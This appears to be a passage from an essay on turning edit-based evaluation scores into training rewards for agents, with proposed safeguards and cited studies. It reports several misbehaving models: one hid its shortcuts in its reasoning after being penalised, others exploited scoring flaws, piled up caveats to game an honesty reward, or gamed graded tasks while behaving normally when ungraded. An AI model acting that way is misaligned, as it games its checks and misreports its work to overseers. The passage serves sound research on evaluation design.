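*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of training, the terms models use to discuss shortcuts became 61% less frequent. But features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If those features are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, the unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4/11.2 ≈ 4.1).

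This was a small run and not part of any production model. In a comparable run where the penalty was applied without access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate, which is good evidence that the penalty in the first run caused the model to stop mentioning them. In the incentive model, the penalty's q was high for shortcuts that the AI model admitted and low for the rest.

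Rewarding agents for passing a test with edited inputs could remove the test's most useful warning signs. Agents that keep an old answer after the input changes often report that the data support it only partly. If the reward penalises that admission, training will favour agents that claim full support. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Google's policy of not training against its monitors or using their output as a training signal. A tester can likewise record what the agent says about its evidence without using it in the reward.

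Even without such a penalty, a clean transcript doesn't guarantee that the agent did what it described. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that open models learned to exploit flaws in their scoring while their written reasoning described solving the problem. This happened when the training included a KL penalty, a common term that discourages a model from drifting far from its starting point.

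Another approach is to teach the model to admit shortcuts before any reward encourages it to take them. In *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues trained a model to say when a hint in the prompt, such as a professor's opinion, had influenced its answer. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for following misleading hints. Afterwards, 6% of its responses took the shortcut without admitting it, compared with 88% without the preparatory training. The preparatory training did not stop the model from taking shortcuts, but it made them visible. For a third version, first trained to resist hints, the figure was 99%. Siegel and Turpin add in *Beyond the Black Box* that the final test used kinds of hints left out of the preparatory training. Training a model to ignore some irrelevant details evidently did not protect it against others once it was rewarded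 for following them.

Agents can also exploit rewards for candour. According to Xataka's *Anthropic detuvo el entrenamiento de su nueva IA por una sencilla razón* (2026), Anthropic's Mythos Preview learned during training that piling up caveats raised its score on a reward meant to encourage honesty. The company went back to a version from three days earlier and changed the training task. A caveat should therefore earn credit only if it is specific and true, such as "the file lists no variant".

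### Edit-based scores as a training reward

Turk suggests that the score from the edited cancer records could serve as a "dense reward" for training agents, one that gives frequent feedback. The idea has some appeal because a model can earn an ordinary accuracy reward by remembering what doctors usually recommend, but memory helps less when the same patient's record appears with a different test result. Turk has not tried it in training, and the current scoring rule would need several changes first.

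The most serious problem is the half mark for acknowledging removed surgery without changing the advice. Adding that one sentence would be the easiest way for a model in training to raise its score. In the incentive model, if a caught copy still earns half of w and a wrongly failed honest report earns nothing, the condition becomes

q/2 − f ≥ (c − e)/w

and the check has to catch 80% of copies instead of 40%.

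Training on the medically incoherent surgery edits would also teach a model to follow charts that a doctor would question. Turk's planned half mark for pointing out the incoherence would help only if the grader limits it to records that are incoherent. Otherwise, adding "this record makes no sense" to every answer would become another way to earn marks.

All of Turk's edits also call for different advice, so the score never penalises a model for changing its advice needlessly. The score also compares two sets of recommendations without measuring whether the first was good. A safer reward would require the right advice on both the original and the edited record, and would include records where the advice should stay the same.

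The judge is a weak point too. When Turk had Claude Opus rescore the five models that GPT-5.4 had judged, the kappa between the two judges ranged from 0.61 to 0.69. That is enough agreement for comparing averages, but a model trained against one judge could learn what that judge tends to reward. Scoring a sample with a second judge that isn't used in training would reveal this, because the two judges' scores would diverge.

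### Safeguards and their costs

Some agents exploit flaws in scoring far more than others. Gray Swan, a startup that tests AI models, found rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. A low rate is reassuring about the model as released, but it is weak evidence about what the model would learn if trained on a new reward with its own flaws.

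Training should include null edits, which change the input but not the correct conclusion. If the training uses only the original G1 file and the version with the common variant, the agent can learn to write the "benign" report whenever the variant is not c.412C>T, without doing any analysis. Switching to the other rare variant, which is still "likely pathogenic", would expose this rule, but renaming the sample would not.

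If a share s of the edited files are flips and the rest switch to the other rare variant, always writing "benign" gives the right classification with frequency s, and always keeping the old classification is right with frequency 1 − s. With the earlier payoffs and 80% flips, the "benign" rule earns 7 and reanalysis earns 5. With an even split, both rules earn 4, which is less than reanalysis earns. The drawback is that half of the edited runs no longer test whether the conclusion changes when it should.

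If every edit changes the variant, the agent can learn to redo the analysis only when the variant looks unfamiliar. The tester could vary which detail is edited, for example by leaving the patient's file alone and changing the population table so that the original variant, c.412C>T, appears on 8% of gene copies. The agent then has no new variant name to copy into its report. Each new kind of edit needs its own reference calculation and list of expected changes, which may take a specialist's time.

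Sampling the claims at random reduces grading but makes the reward from a single run noisier, so training needs more runs. Checking more claims reduces the noise but also raises f. If each check wrongly fails a correct claim 5% of the time, two checks fail about 10% of honest reports and six fail about 26%.

Instead of an original and an edited file, a tester can use real cases that differ naturally, such as two patients with different variants. Their records make medical sense, and the metadata contains no traces of editing for an agent to find. This matters because agents can behave differently when they know that someone is grading them. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an Anthropic experiment of August 2026 in which Qi and colleagues deliberately trained a version of Claude on badly designed tasks. The model then gamed other graded tasks but behaved normally where no grading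 was involved. Natural pairs usually differ in many details at once, however, so the tester can't attribute a changed conclusion to any one of them. Someone also has to establish the right answer for each case.

The tester should hold back whole kinds of edit from training, as well as individual files. If the agent improves on the kinds it trained on but not on the others, it has probably learned the test. Holding edits back leaves fewer to train on, and the reserved ones become less reliable as they are reused to choose between versions. Suppose a developer compares 20 versions of an agent on 30 reserved tasks, and every version has a true pass rate of 50%. If the results are independent, the best version will score about 67% on average by luck alone. The developer therefore needs fresh tasks to measure the winning version, and should stop treating the old ones as unseen.
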